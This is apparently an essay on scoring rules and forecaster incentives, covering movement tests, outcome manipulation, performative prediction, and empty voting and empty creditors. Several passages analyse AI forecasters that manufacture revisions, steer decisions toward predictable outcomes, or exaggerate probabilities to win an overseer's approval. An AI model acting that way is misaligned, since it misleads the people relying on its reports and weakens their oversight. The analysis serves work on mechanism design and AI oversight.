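Write p for today's belief and p′ for tomorrow's. Because p′ averages out to p, the expected squared revision is the average of p′² minus p². Now take p(1 − p) as a measure of uncertainty, which is greatest at one half and zero at 0 and 1. The expected fall in this measure between today and tomorrow is also the average of p′² minus p². So each squared revision is matched, on average, by an equal fall in uncertainty. By the time the outcome is known, no uncertainty remains, and the expected sum of all the squared revisions is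 the uncertainty at the start:

expected total movement = p(1 − p).

The expected sum of squared revisions is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 0.5, 0.21 for one that starts at 0.7, and 0.09 for one that starts at 0.9. This total includes the last revision, to 0 or 1, when the outcome is known.

Augenblick and Rabin built a statistical test on this result in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). A 2019 draft of the paper illustrates the result with two coin tosses. A forecaster starts with a 0.25 probability of two heads. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0 and stays there, for a total movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The average would be the same if the forecaster saw both coins at once or learned about them through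 a long series of hints.

As long as forecasts are honest, the average total of their squared moves is fixed from the start, however dramatic the news. A forecaster that gains from those moves can raise this average only by making revisions that its information doesn't justify.

Movement is also closely related to accuracy. In the merger story, a call to an antitrust lawyer would move the advisor's belief from 0.7 to either 0.95 or 0.45. The squared revision is 0.0625 in both cases, so with a $1,000 fee under the quadratic rule, the call was worth $62.50. For an honest forecaster, pay for squared movement and pay for accuracy reward information equally. The two differ when a forecaster revises without learning anything, because that adds movement but doesn't improve the score.

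In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), a forecasting agent's average squared error fell from 0.200 to 0.160 as it researched 229 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. If its revisions were honest, their squares should add up to about 0.040 per question, which is the drop in error. A much larger total would suggest that the agent was also revising its forecasts for no good reason.

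### How much data does the test need?

Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and alternates daily between 0.5 and 0.7. Each swing adds 0.04 to the sum of squared changes, so after seven swings the sum exceeds 0.25, the average for an honest forecaster. But an honest forecaster will sometimes exceed that average too, so a client needs to know how large a sum should raise suspicion.

An honest forecast that starts at one half has an average total movement of at most 0.25, so its total movement can exceed 5 no more than 5% of the time. A single forecast that moves by more than 5 is therefore enough to reject honesty at the usual 5% level. With more elaborate proofs, Augenblick and Rabin lowered this cutoff to 2.69 and then to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true cutoff is close to 1.31. The forecaster in the example would reach 1.31 after about 30 swings and 2.07 after about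 50.

Most manufactured movement would be less blatant, so a client would have to combine many questions to detect it. Bounds that hold for every possible pattern of news are too loose to help much. For 200 questions that start at one half, honest forecasts produce a total movement of 50 on average, but the bounds allow anything from 14.6 to 85.4. Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend an ordinary statistical test of whether movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty on average. As a rule of thumb, they use the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about 12 honest forecasts starting at one half, or 33 starting at 0.9.

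The number of questions needed to detect a given excess depends on how the news arrives. If an honest belief moves in many small steps, its total movement from one half has a standard deviation of about 0.20. The excess then reaches twice its standard error after roughly this many unrelated questions:

| Excess movement | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 270 |
| 20% | 70 |
| 50% | 11 |

A client that hires an advisor for one merger will rarely have enough data, while a website that publishes hundreds of forecasts a year will.

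The test needs probabilities, so it doesn't work on an analyst's earnings estimates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of estimates, however erratic, could be honest if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. If the forecaster states a full probability distribution each time, *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) gives a way to test the sequence from its revisions alone.

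### Telling manufactured movement from ordinary mistakes

Excess movement is common among people with nothing to gain from it. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and who earned money for taking part but not for accuracy. They moved their forecasts 20% too much. Among the more active forecasters, those with a lot of excess movement in the first half of a year usually had a lot in the second (a correlation of 0.71). Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, or about 1% with very small trades left out. Forecasts from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little.

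Part of the explanation may be that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern in an experiment and in market data. A forecaster who follows a trickle of minor news would then revise their forecast too much without meaning to.

AI models make similar mistakes. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five leading language models choose experiments in chemistry and biology, and all five overreacted to new results. The researchers first had to correct the test, because random errors in measuring a belief look like extra movement and can make a rational forecaster fail. *Martingale Score* (2025) instead checks whether a model's earlier belief predicts its revisions.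 It found the opposite fault in tasks such as forecasting real events, where models stayed too close to their first opinion.

The test also misses some kinds of manipulation. Choosing when to publish doesn't change the expected total movement, so an advisor that holds back news until the most profitable day still passes. Constantly exaggerating a rare risk produces less movement than an honest forecast would, but an advisor can hide this. If it believes a disaster has a 5% chance but reports 20% until the outcome is known, its total movement averages 0.07, while an honest forecast starting at 20% would average 0.16. Adding eight swings of 0.1 that no news justifies would raise its average to 0.15, close to the honest figure. Comparing its forecasts with how often disasters actually happen would expose the exaggeration, but for rare events that takes many years.

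Excess movement is therefore a reason to look further, and the most useful comparison is with the forecaster's usual behavior. If an advisor's forecasts move 20% too much whether or not it owns options, it probably overreacts to news. If the excess appears only while it owns options, or only for the companies it has options on, error is a much less likely explanation. A developer could test an AI forecaster directly by running the same model on the same questions with and without a position that gains from large moves.

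## What if the forecaster can influence the event?

Most of the argument so far assumes that the advisor can't affect the merger. In practice, it might call a large shareholder before the vote, pass a document to a regulator, or publish a forecast that other shareholders act on. The advisor can then increase its reward for accuracy by changing the outcome.

### Two motives to interfere

The advisor's first motive is to push the outcome toward its report. On a $1,000 fee under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.7 earns $400 more if the merger closes, so a phone call that raises the probability of closing by 0.1 adds $40 to the expected fee. After reporting 0.2, the advisor would gain by discouraging shareholders from supporting the merger.

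The second motive is to make the event more predictable, and it applies even before the advisor has reported anything. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 if its belief is 0.5, and about 0.95 if its belief is 0.95. If the advisor can raise the probability of closing from 0.5 to 0.95 and then report 0.95, it earns about $200 more on average. It would earn the same by lowering the probability to 0.05 and reporting 0.05.

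Wrecking a deal is usually easier than guaranteeing one. An advisor that believes a merger has a 70% chance of going through expects to earn $790 by reporting honestly. If it can stop the merger by leaking a damaging document, it can report 0 and collect the full $1,000 for a perfect forecast, while the client loses the merger.

The rule pays the advisor the same amount whether they became more certain by finding something out or by arranging the result. Interfering is therefore worthwhile for the same reason that calling an antitrust lawyer was.

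A forecaster that can also bet has more to gain, because its profit is no longer limited to the fee. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models this for bets that depend on the price of an asset. Manipulators take money from other bettors and make the asset's price less informative.

### Can a payment reward accuracy and leave the forecaster indifferent?

Suppose the client pays A(q) if the merger closes and B(q) if it fails. If the advisor is to be indifferent between the outcomes whatever it reports, A(q) has to equal B(q) for every q. The advisor's expected payment is then

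pA(q) + (1 − p)B(q) = A(q),

which doesn't contain p. The most profitable report is therefore the same for an advisor that is sure the merger will close as for one that is sure it will fail. Honesty can be a best choice for both only if every report earns the same amount, and then accuracy earns nothing.

The client could remove the gap between the two payments afterwards, by withholding the extra $400 if the advisor has reported 0.7 and the merger closes. This might work once, if the advisor doesn't expect it. But subtracting the gap, 2q − 1, from the payment for a completed merger leaves a payment of 1 − q² whether or not the merger closes, so an advisor that expects the deduction does best by reporting 0, whatever it believes. (If the client instead always cuts the larger payment down to the smaller one, the best report is always 0.5.) An AI trained with this deduction over many rounds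 would presumably learn to report 0.

The same limit applies to a forecaster that fully hedges its own score, so its best report is the market price rather than its belief.

A smaller fee weakens the lawyer's preference for one outcome. With a $10 fee, a report of 0.7 creates a gap of only $4, but the lawyer's information is then worth only 62.5 cents. The client needs a fee that makes it worthwhile for the lawyer to investigate but not to interfere, and there may not be one.

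The proof covers payments that depend only on one forecaster's report and one outcome. A client who wants to do better has to base the payment on something else as well, or accept that the forecaster will have a preference and decide which outcome the payment should favor.

### Paying more for the outcome the client wants

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, note that a prediction market on terrorist attacks could reward someone for carrying one out, and that a company's internal market on a product launch could reward sabotage. They look for "principal-aligned" payments, under which a forecaster never gains from an action that makes the client worse off.

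For a yes-or-no event, this means never paying more in the outcome the client dislikes. The quadratic rule fails this test for a terrorist attack, because anyone who reports more than 0.5 earns more if the attack happens. The client can fix that by adding a bonus of 1 when there is no attack:

| Reported probability of an attack | Ordinary payment: attack / no attack | Payment with bonus: attack / no attack |
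|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 / 0.19 | 0.99 / 1.19 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so a risk-neutral forecaster still reports its belief. A risk-averse forecaster now benefits if there is no attack, so it will overstate the danger.

The bonus is also expensive. Shi and colleagues proved that with n forecasters, an aligned mechanism can cost the client on the order of n times as much in the worst case as one that isn't aligned. Under an ordinary market scoring rule, the client in effect pays for one forecast no matter how many people take part, because each forecaster pays the one before. But a forecaster who raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.7 is still $1,000 better off if the attack happens. Any of the forecasters might be able to cause the attack, so the client has to promise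 each of them a bonus.

This approach requires the client to know which outcome it prefers. It also leaves out a common use of forecasts, which is choosing between options. As *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out, the client in this model only observes what happens and pays.

### Traders who also vote on the outcome

A single voter has little power over a national election but much more over a committee's decision. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) gives the example of members of Congress and their staff, who may know how a vote is likely to go partly because they can influence it.

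In the model, Alice and Bob each have private information that favours yes or no. Alice moves the market price from 0.5 to a price of her choice, Bob may then move it again, and afterwards both vote. The contract pays 1 for two yes votes, 0.5 for a split and 0 for two no votes. Under the quadratic rule, each trader earns more the closer they bring the price to the payout.

Suppose Alice raises the price to x. She will then vote yes, because that makes her trade more profitable. Bob can do one of two things:

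- He can vote yes as well and move the price to 1, which earns him (1 − x)².
- He can vote no, so that the vote is split, and move the price to 0.5, which earns him (x − 0.5)².

Voting yes is more profitable for Bob than voting no if x is below 0.75, and equally profitable if x is 0.75. So if Alice expects Bob to trade, she sets the price at 0.75 and both vote yes. She earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625. If she thinks Bob's information probably favours no, she sets the price at 0.25 instead, and both vote no.

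Alice's price determines how Bob votes, even if his own information supports the opposite vote. The market still looks perfectly accurate because the final price matches the vote.

Alice gives an honest estimate of the result only when Bob is very unlikely to trade. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that his information favours yes, his chance of trading has to be below about 5%. Otherwise she sets the price at 0.75, which reveals very little of what she knows.

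### When the forecast itself changes the event

A forecast can also change an event because people read it. Researchers call this performative prediction, a term Perdomo and others introduced in 2020.

Suppose the merger has a 0.7 chance of closing, but some shareholders like to vote with the expected winner. If the advisor publishes a forecast of q, the probability becomes

f(q) = 0.7 + 0.25(q − 0.7).

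A report of 0.7 is self-consistent, because the probability is still 0.7 after the advisor publishes it. Publishing a report of 0.9 raises the probability only to 0.75, so that report isn't self-consistent. Mathematicians call a self-consistent report a fixed point of f.

The advisor can earn slightly more than it would by reporting the fixed point, 0.7. If it reports 0.71 instead, the error reduces its expected fee by at most $0.10. But the higher report also makes the merger 0.0025 more likely to close, and because the advisor is paid about $400 more if it closes, this adds about $1. Under the quadratic rule, its best report is 0.8, which makes the true probability 0.725 and raises its expected fee from $790 to $795.

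Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived a formula for the best report when the probability drifts towards the forecast like this. If the 0.25 in the example changes, the results are:

| Influence of the forecast | Best report | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.725 | 0.7025 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

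The advisor overstates a probability that starts above one half and understates one that starts below it. Chan found the opposite pattern when confident forecasts make an event less certain, for example because a candidate's supporters stay home if victory looks assured.

A different scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for any strictly proper rule there are response functions whose only fixed point isn't the best report. Under fairly mild assumptions about which response functions are likely, the best report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at 0 or 1. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random response functions, the average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

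Their example of a bank run shows how much damage this could do. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports q, the probability becomes

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, the AI can expect these scores:

| Published probability of a run | Resulting probability | Expected score |
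|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.922 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.910 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.760 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.910 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.946 |

The AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run almost certain. Even if it had to choose a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate once announced, it would be indifferent between a 10% chance of a run and a 90% chance.

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the forecaster's best report as close to self-consistent as the client likes, provided the forecast's effect on the event has a known limit. These rules are impractical because the penalty for a given error has to be vastly larger at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. The rules also favour either the highest or the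 lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Another approach is to train an AI as if its forecast had no effect. The developer publishes a forecast, sees what happens, adjusts the forecast towards the result and repeats. In the merger example, a forecast of 0.9 would move to 0.75, then 0.7125, and eventually to 0.7. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 rises to 0.9. The final forecast is honest and the AI has no reason to aim for a run, but the starting point determines whether a run is likely.

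Chan suggests paying a fixed salary and fining the forecaster if an audit finds that it misreported. Because accuracy isn't rewarded, the forecaster can affect its pay only by avoiding the fine. But the auditors need to be able to recognise a misreport, which is difficult when a dishonest forecast looks as plausible as an honest one. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

### Forecasting each decision separately

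Sometimes no forecast would remain correct once people responded to it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that introduces social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%. Distancing then keeps cases low, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of few cases is also wrong, because the government does nothing and cases rise. They propose making a separate forecast for each decision, in this case few cases with distancing and many without it. Both forecasts can be right whatever the government does.

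This requires the forecast to affect the event only through the decision. A forecast of what will happen if the board recommends the merger can still change the result when shareholders read it too. Each decision also has to be described in enough detail, because the forecast can still influence anything the description leaves open, such as when the board announces its decision.

Even when those conditions hold, the forecaster can try to steer the decision. Suppose a board can propose a cash deal with a 0.5 chance of closing or a share swap with a 0.25 chance, and will choose whichever its advisor says is more likely to close. If the advisor is honest, the board chooses cash and the advisor expects a score of 0.75. If the advisor says the cash deal has only a 0.2 chance, the board chooses the swap and the advisor expects 0.81, because the swap's result is easier to predict. The cash deal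 then never happens, so nobody will find out that the forecast for it was false. Othman and Sandholm described this problem in 2010, and Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't solve it in general.

One remedy is to pay the advisor partly by results. The client could pay $1,000 if the deal closes, plus up to $200 for accuracy. The advisor then expects $650 if it is honest and $412.50 if it steers the board towards the swap. For this to work, the client has to know how much it values each result, and that its options differ in expected value by more than the accuracy payment (here they differ by $250, and the payment is at most $200). Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a similar scheme in *Decision Scoring Rules*, in which the expert gets a fixed share of the firm. As with McCarthy's weatherman who buys the business, the client gets honest advice by giving the forecaster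 a stake.

Boeken and colleagues' other remedy is to stop rewarding predictability. If the true probability is f, the forecaster expects to lose (q − f)² through error and f(1 − f) because the event is uncertain, and the client can try to charge only for the error. If the same forecast and decision apply to n independent cases, and the event occurs in a fraction r of them, the client can charge

(r − q)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

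which on average equals (q − f)². The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the client towards a predictable option. This needs at least two cases, so it could work for loan defaults but not for a single merger. It also doesn't remove every reason to interfere, since a lender that forecast too many defaults would still gain by causing some.

A client can also choose at random, with known probabilities, and give more weight to scores from decisions it was unlikely to make. If it picks the cash deal 90% of the time and the swap 10%, it multiplies the score for the cash deal forecast by 10/9 and the score for the swap forecast by 10. Both forecasts then matter equally to the advisor. But the client must be willing to make the worse choice occasionally, and Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, doubts that a human decision-maker could commit to this when some options are very bad.

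### Forecasters who compete

Hudson proposes asking two forecasters about each decision and rewarding each one with its own score minus the other's, as Neyman and Roughgarden did to prevent collusion. This also removes the incentive to steer the event, because a more predictable event raises both scores equally.

Suppose two advisors both know the true probabilities for the cash deal and the swap. If they report honestly, both receive zero, and they would still receive zero if one of them could switch the board to the swap. The board also needs a way to stop one advisor from understating the better deal's chances. In one version, it uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each deal. If one advisor says 0.2 for cash and the other says 0.5, the board uses 0.5 and chooses cash. The advisor who lied by saying 0.2 then expects to lose 0.09 to the other.

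The proof that accuracy pay always creates a preference doesn't apply here, because each advisor's payment also depends on its rival's report. An advisor's payments in the two outcomes differ by 2(q₁ − q₂), where q₁ is its own report and q₂ is its rival's. When the reports match, neither advisor cares which outcome occurs, but each would still lose money on average by moving its report away from the truth.

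Hudson proved that, if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, only zero-sum payments like this can produce both honest forecasts and the client's preferred decision. The result assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one reports 0.9 and the other 0.6, the first is $600 better off if the event happens than if it doesn't, and the motive to interfere returns.

A reader of Hudson's online post on joint scoring rules asked whether competing forecasters might try to make the world less predictable, and Hudson replied that the payment prevents this too. Hudson is right when the forecasters know the same things, but a forecaster that knows more than its rival can gain by steering the client towards questions the rival can't answer.

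Hudson tested the idea on small AI models in a simulation with eight possible decisions and eight outcomes. Models trained on their own score learned to steer the client towards predictable decisions. They forecast the results of those decisions well but became less accurate about the others, and the client's results stopped improving. With models trained on the zero-sum payment, both accuracy and the client's results kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training removed steering that a model had already learned. When the competing forecasts differed slightly, zero-sum training removed it faster than training in which the forecasts had no influence. The experiments were deliberately simple, and Hudson says the method still needs testing on more complex problems.

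### Experts who care about the decision

The forecasters in the examples so far care only about their payments. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who also care what the client decides. For example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster about rain before choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

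Suppose the mayor books the hall if the reported probability of rain is above 0.4, and a booking is worth $100 to the forecaster. A forecaster who believes 0.35 can gain the $100 by reporting just over 0.4, which lowers the expected score by about $2.50 on a $1,000 fee. Boutilier's solution is to subtract $100 from the fee whenever the mayor books the hall. The forecaster's total gain is then just the score, so honesty is best again. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold.

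The mayor does need to know what each decision is worth to the forecaster in every kind of weather. Boutilier proved that if the mayor knows each value to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. Consistently deducting the low end of each range, for example, cuts this to δ. If the mayor knows that the hall is worth between $90 and $110 and deducts $90, the forecaster may still have $20 to gain, and would then be willing to move its report by up to 0.14. This changes the decision only when the forecaster's belief was already fairly close to the threshold, where the mayor loses less by choosing wrongly.

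The deduction can also drive experts away. A forecaster that expects the mayor to book the hall anyway may prefer to say nothing and keep the full $100. To be sure the forecaster takes part, the mayor may have to raise the fee by as much as the forecaster could gain from its preferred decision. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing experts whose interests are close to the client's, or who don't care much about the decision.

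A client may have no way to charge an AI for a decision the AI wants. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an AI that reports an action's probability of success to an overseer, who decides whether to approve the action. The AI is scored for accuracy but also values approval. To allow for exaggeration, the overseer requires a higher probability than would otherwise be needed.

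Suppose the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.6 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the AI on the quadratic score. The AI will then exaggerate by up to 0.2 to get approval, because exaggerating by 0.2 lowers its expected score by 0.2² = 0.04. If the overseer sets the bar at 0.8, an AI that believes the chance is 0.65 will report 0.8 and get approval, but one that believes it is 0.55 won't, because it would lose more than approval is worth. The overseer approves exactly the actions it wanted to, although many of the reports are false.

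To set the bar, the overseer has to know how much the AI values approval compared with accuracy. If approval were worth 0.25, the bar would have to be 1.1, which no probability can reach. Even with the bar at 1, any AI with a belief above 0.5 would gain by claiming to be certain, so the overseer couldn't tell whether its belief was above 0.6.

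## What have hedged shareholders and creditors done with their influence?

Shareholders vote on mergers, and lenders decide whether a struggling borrower gets more time. They have these powers partly because their own money is at stake. But both can hedge their investments without losing these powers, and some have done so.

### Votes without a stake

In July 2004, the drug company Mylan Laboratories agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals. King's shareholders would receive 0.9 Mylan shares for each King share, a 61% premium, if the shareholders of both companies approved. *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the hedge fund manager Perry tried to get the deal approved.

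Perry already owned 4.3 million King shares, on which it had lost about $20 million. After the announcement, it sold Mylan shares short so that it would profit if the merger closed. Suppose King trades at $12 and Mylan at $18. Selling 0.9 of a Mylan share brings in $16.20 and a King share costs $12, which leaves $4.20. If the merger closes, the King share turns into 0.9 of a Mylan share, which Perry returns to the lender. Perry keeps the $4.20 whatever Mylan is worth by then. If the merger fails, Perry doesn't make that profit and may lose money.

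In September, the investor Carl Icahn disclosed a 6.8% stake in Mylan and opposed the merger. Perry responded by buying 26.6 million Mylan shares, or 9.89% of the company, to vote in favour. The shares were worth about $492 million, but Perry hedged all of them. For 21 million, two banks agreed to make up any fall in the price and collect any rise. Perry hedged the rest with short sales. After interest, the whole arrangement cost $5.76 million.

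Here is what each position would earn in the example if the merger closed:

| Position | Mylan stays at $18 | Mylan falls to $12 |
|---|---|---|
| One Mylan share, unhedged | $0 | −$6 |
| One Mylan share, hedged | $0 | $0 |
| One King share, with 0.9 of a Mylan share sold short | $4.20 | $4.20 |

An ordinary Mylan shareholder who expected the merger to cut the share price to $12 would vote against it. Perry would vote for it, because it couldn't lose money on its Mylan shares and would make money on its King shares. Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, call this empty voting, which means having substantially more votes than economic ownership.

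Perry had the banks trade abroad or after hours so that the purchases wouldn't show up in public reports. Otherwise, other investors would have seen that the merger was now more likely to pass, and the gap between the two share prices would have narrowed while Perry was still buying King. By 11 November, Perry stood to gain $41.7 million from the merger, so the votes were worth their cost if they raised the chance of the merger by about 14 percentage points. Perry could also forecast the outcome better than the market could, because nobody else knew about its large block of votes.

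We don't know whether those votes would have approved a deal that hurt Mylan. In December, King announced that it would have to restate several years of earnings, and the companies called off the merger in February 2005, for reasons the SEC describes as unrelated to Perry's trading. The SEC later censured Perry and fined it $150,000 for disclosing its stake too late, not for planning to vote hedged shares. Perry settled without admitting or denying the findings.

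Hedged voters may have decided the outcome of a buyout vote in Hong Kong. In early 2006, Henderson Land offered to buy out the minority shareholders of its affiliate Henderson Investment. Most minority shareholders favoured the offer, but holders of about 2.5% of the company's shares could block it. Holders of 2.7% voted no, and the share price fell 17% the day after the result. According to the press reports that Hu and Black rely on, one or more hedge funds seem to have borrowed shares for long enough to get the votes, voted no, and sold the shares short before anyone else knew the result. If so, the funds acted much like an advisor that wrecks a merger so that it can correctly forecast failure.

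Hu and Black also see possible benefits, since borrowing shares can move votes from passive investors to better-informed ones. In 2002, the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of the property company British Land, borrowed almost 42 million more shares, and voted over 9% of the company's shares in favour of breaking it up. Unlike Perry, Laxey would have gained if its proposal raised the share price, so it had an incentive to vote well, though a small one relative to its votes.

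### Insurance that makes default attractive

Lenders can hedge with a credit default swap, which is insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower goes bankrupt or fails to pay. The payout is usually the debt's face value minus its value after the default. Since 2009, the standard North American contract has paid nothing if the borrower and its lenders agree to restructure the debt out of court.

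Suppose a company owes a lender 100 and can't pay in full. The lender would recover 70 if it agreed to a restructuring and 40 if the company defaulted. Without insurance, it prefers the restructuring by 30. A swap on the whole loan would pay 60 after a default, and a swap on half of it would pay 30. Leaving out the premium, which the lender has paid either way, it ends up with:

| Share of the loan insured | After a restructuring | After a default |
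|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40 |
| 25% | 70 | 55 |
| 50% | 70 | 70 |
| 75% | 70 | 85 |
| 100% | 70 | 100 |
| 150% | 70 | 130 |

The lender is indifferent between default and restructuring when it has insured half the loan. With any more insurance, it prefers default, even though default destroys 30 of the loan's value. This can happen without the lender insuring more than it is owed, because the swap covers its loss in a default but not in a restructuring. If the swap also covered the loss of 30 in a restructuring, a fully insured lender would get 100 either way.

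Hu and Black later called such lenders "empty creditors". These lenders keep a creditor's legal rights, including the right to refuse a restructuring, but no longer lose money if the borrower fails.

### Why a borrower might want an insured lender

The company in the example could still avoid default by offering more than 70. A lender with 75% insurance would accept anything above 85. Insurance therefore strengthens the lender's bargaining position. Bolton and Oehmke (2011) show in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* that this can help borrowers get loans.

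In their model, a company borrows for a project that produces income at two dates, with the debt due at the first. The company may have the cash to pay but claim that it doesn't, and no court can check. It can offer the lender part of the project's future income instead. The lender may have to accept, since closing the project would recover little or nothing.

Write C for the future income, λ for the fraction left after the costs of renegotiating, and q for the lender's share of what is left. If the company makes its payment, R, it keeps all of C. If it pretends to be short of cash, it keeps R but only gets (1 − q)λC of the future income. It therefore pays only if

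R ≤ C[1 − λ(1 − q)].

With C = 100, λ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the lender can count on collecting at most 55, however profitable the project is. If the lender has a swap that pays 90 when the company goes bankrupt, it will refuse any offer below 90, which is everything left after the costs of renegotiating. The company then gains nothing by pretending it can't pay, so it will pay up to 100. Projects that lenders would have turned down can now get a loan.

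The trouble is that lenders choose their own level of insurance, and Bolton and Oehmke find that they will often choose too much. Suppose the company really can't pay, and its future income will be 200 with a probability of 0.6 or 100 with a probability of 0.4. After costs, there is 180 or 90 to share. A lender with insurance of 90 always accepts a deal. One with insurance of 180 gets the full 180 when income is high, but when income is low the company can't match the swap, so it goes bankrupt. On average, they receive:

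| Insurance | Lender | Company's owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 54 | 144 |
| 180 | 108 | 0 | 108 |

The lender gains 18 by buying the extra insurance and the owners lose 54, even though the swap's seller foresees the bankruptcies and charges for them. The lender's figures leave out the swap's payout and premium, which cancel on average if the premium is fair. With several lenders the problem can get worse, because a lender that buys extra insurance keeps the whole gain from tougher bargaining but shares the loss from a failed deal with the others.

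Bolton and Oehmke therefore oppose taking away insured lenders' votes or making every restructuring trigger a payout. Either rule would prevent some needless bankruptcies but also remove the company's reason to pay its debts. They suggest disclosing swap positions, which could let the borrower and lender agree on a limit.

### Do more companies go bankrupt?

In *Does the Tail Wag the Dog?*, Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2014) studied companies before and after swaps on their debt began trading. They identified 901 North American companies with swaps between 1997 and 2009, and 1,628 bankruptcies among companies with and without them. After adjusting for size, debt, profitability, share returns and share volatility, they estimated that the start of swap trading raised a company's monthly probability of bankruptcy from 0.14% to 0.47%.

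That estimate is higher than the actual failure rate of companies with swaps. At 0.47% a month, more than 5% would go bankrupt every year, but only 60 of the 901, or 6.7%, did so over the whole period. The gap arises because the estimate applies the effect to a company with the average risk in the sample, while swaps usually cover the debt of large, sound companies. The main analysis included only 42 bankruptcies among companies with swaps, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

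People may start trading swaps on a company because they expect it to get into trouble, which could explain the increase in bankruptcies. Subrahmanyam and colleagues checked for this in two ways, and the increase remained in both analyses. They compared companies that had swaps with others that seemed about equally likely to have them. They also used how much a company's banks hedged against currency movements and how much capital those banks held, which predict whether the banks will use swaps but shouldn't otherwise affect whether the company fails.

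Two further results point towards empty creditors. Among 655 companies whose shares had done very badly for two years running, about 18% went bankrupt, and swaps on a company's debt raised the probability by roughly 20 percentage points. The effect was stronger where more of the contracts paid nothing after a restructuring, as the example of the loan of 100 suggests. But companies also borrowed from more banks once swaps were available, and a larger group of lenders finds it harder to agree on a rescue even if none of them is over-insured. The researchers couldn't see which lenders held swaps.

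Studies disagree on whether lenders insured by credit default swaps hinder restructurings. *Do Empty Creditors Matter?* finds that fewer bondholders accepted offers to exchange distressed debt between 2006 and 2011 when there were swaps on the company's debt. Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel, in *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps*, studied American companies over nearly the same years and found no evidence that swaps led to bankruptcy instead of a negotiated deal. They did find that debt was worth more after an exchange at companies where empty creditors were more likely, which is consistent with insured lenders bargaining harder.

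Perhaps the most direct evidence comes from Germany, where researchers could see the banks' own swap positions. In *Identifying Empty Creditors with a Shock and Microdata*, Degryse, Gündüz and colleagues studied a change in bankruptcy law that took away empty creditors' influence. After the change, companies with swaps written on their debt became less likely to default, especially those whose lenders had hedged more.

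Some evidence also supports the benefits of swaps. Kim, at Warwick Business School, found signs that they lower the part of a company's borrowing costs that comes from the risk of deliberate default. Colonnello, Efing and Zucchi (2019), in *Shareholder Bargaining Power and the Emergence of Empty Creditors*, found more swaps on companies with powerful shareholders, where lenders have most to gain from a stronger bargaining position. Whether swaps help or harm companies overall is still unsettled.

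### Windstream and Aurelius

In 2015, the American telecoms company Windstream spun off much of its network and leased it back. Two years later, the hedge fund Aurelius Capital, which held more than a quarter of one series of Windstream's notes, declared that the deal had broken the notes' terms. Schiller and Berro write in *Court Rejects Windstream's Defenses and Awards Aurelius $310.5 Million* (2019) that Aurelius had by then acquired both Windstream bonds and default swaps.

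Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Aurelius on 15 February 2019. The ruling also put Windstream in default on its other debts, and the company filed for bankruptcy ten days later (Debevoise, *Indenture Breach Ruling leads to Windstream Bankruptcy*, 2019). Windstream's chief executive, Tony Thomas, accused Aurelius of "predatory market manipulation" to profit from its swaps, according to BloombergQuint.

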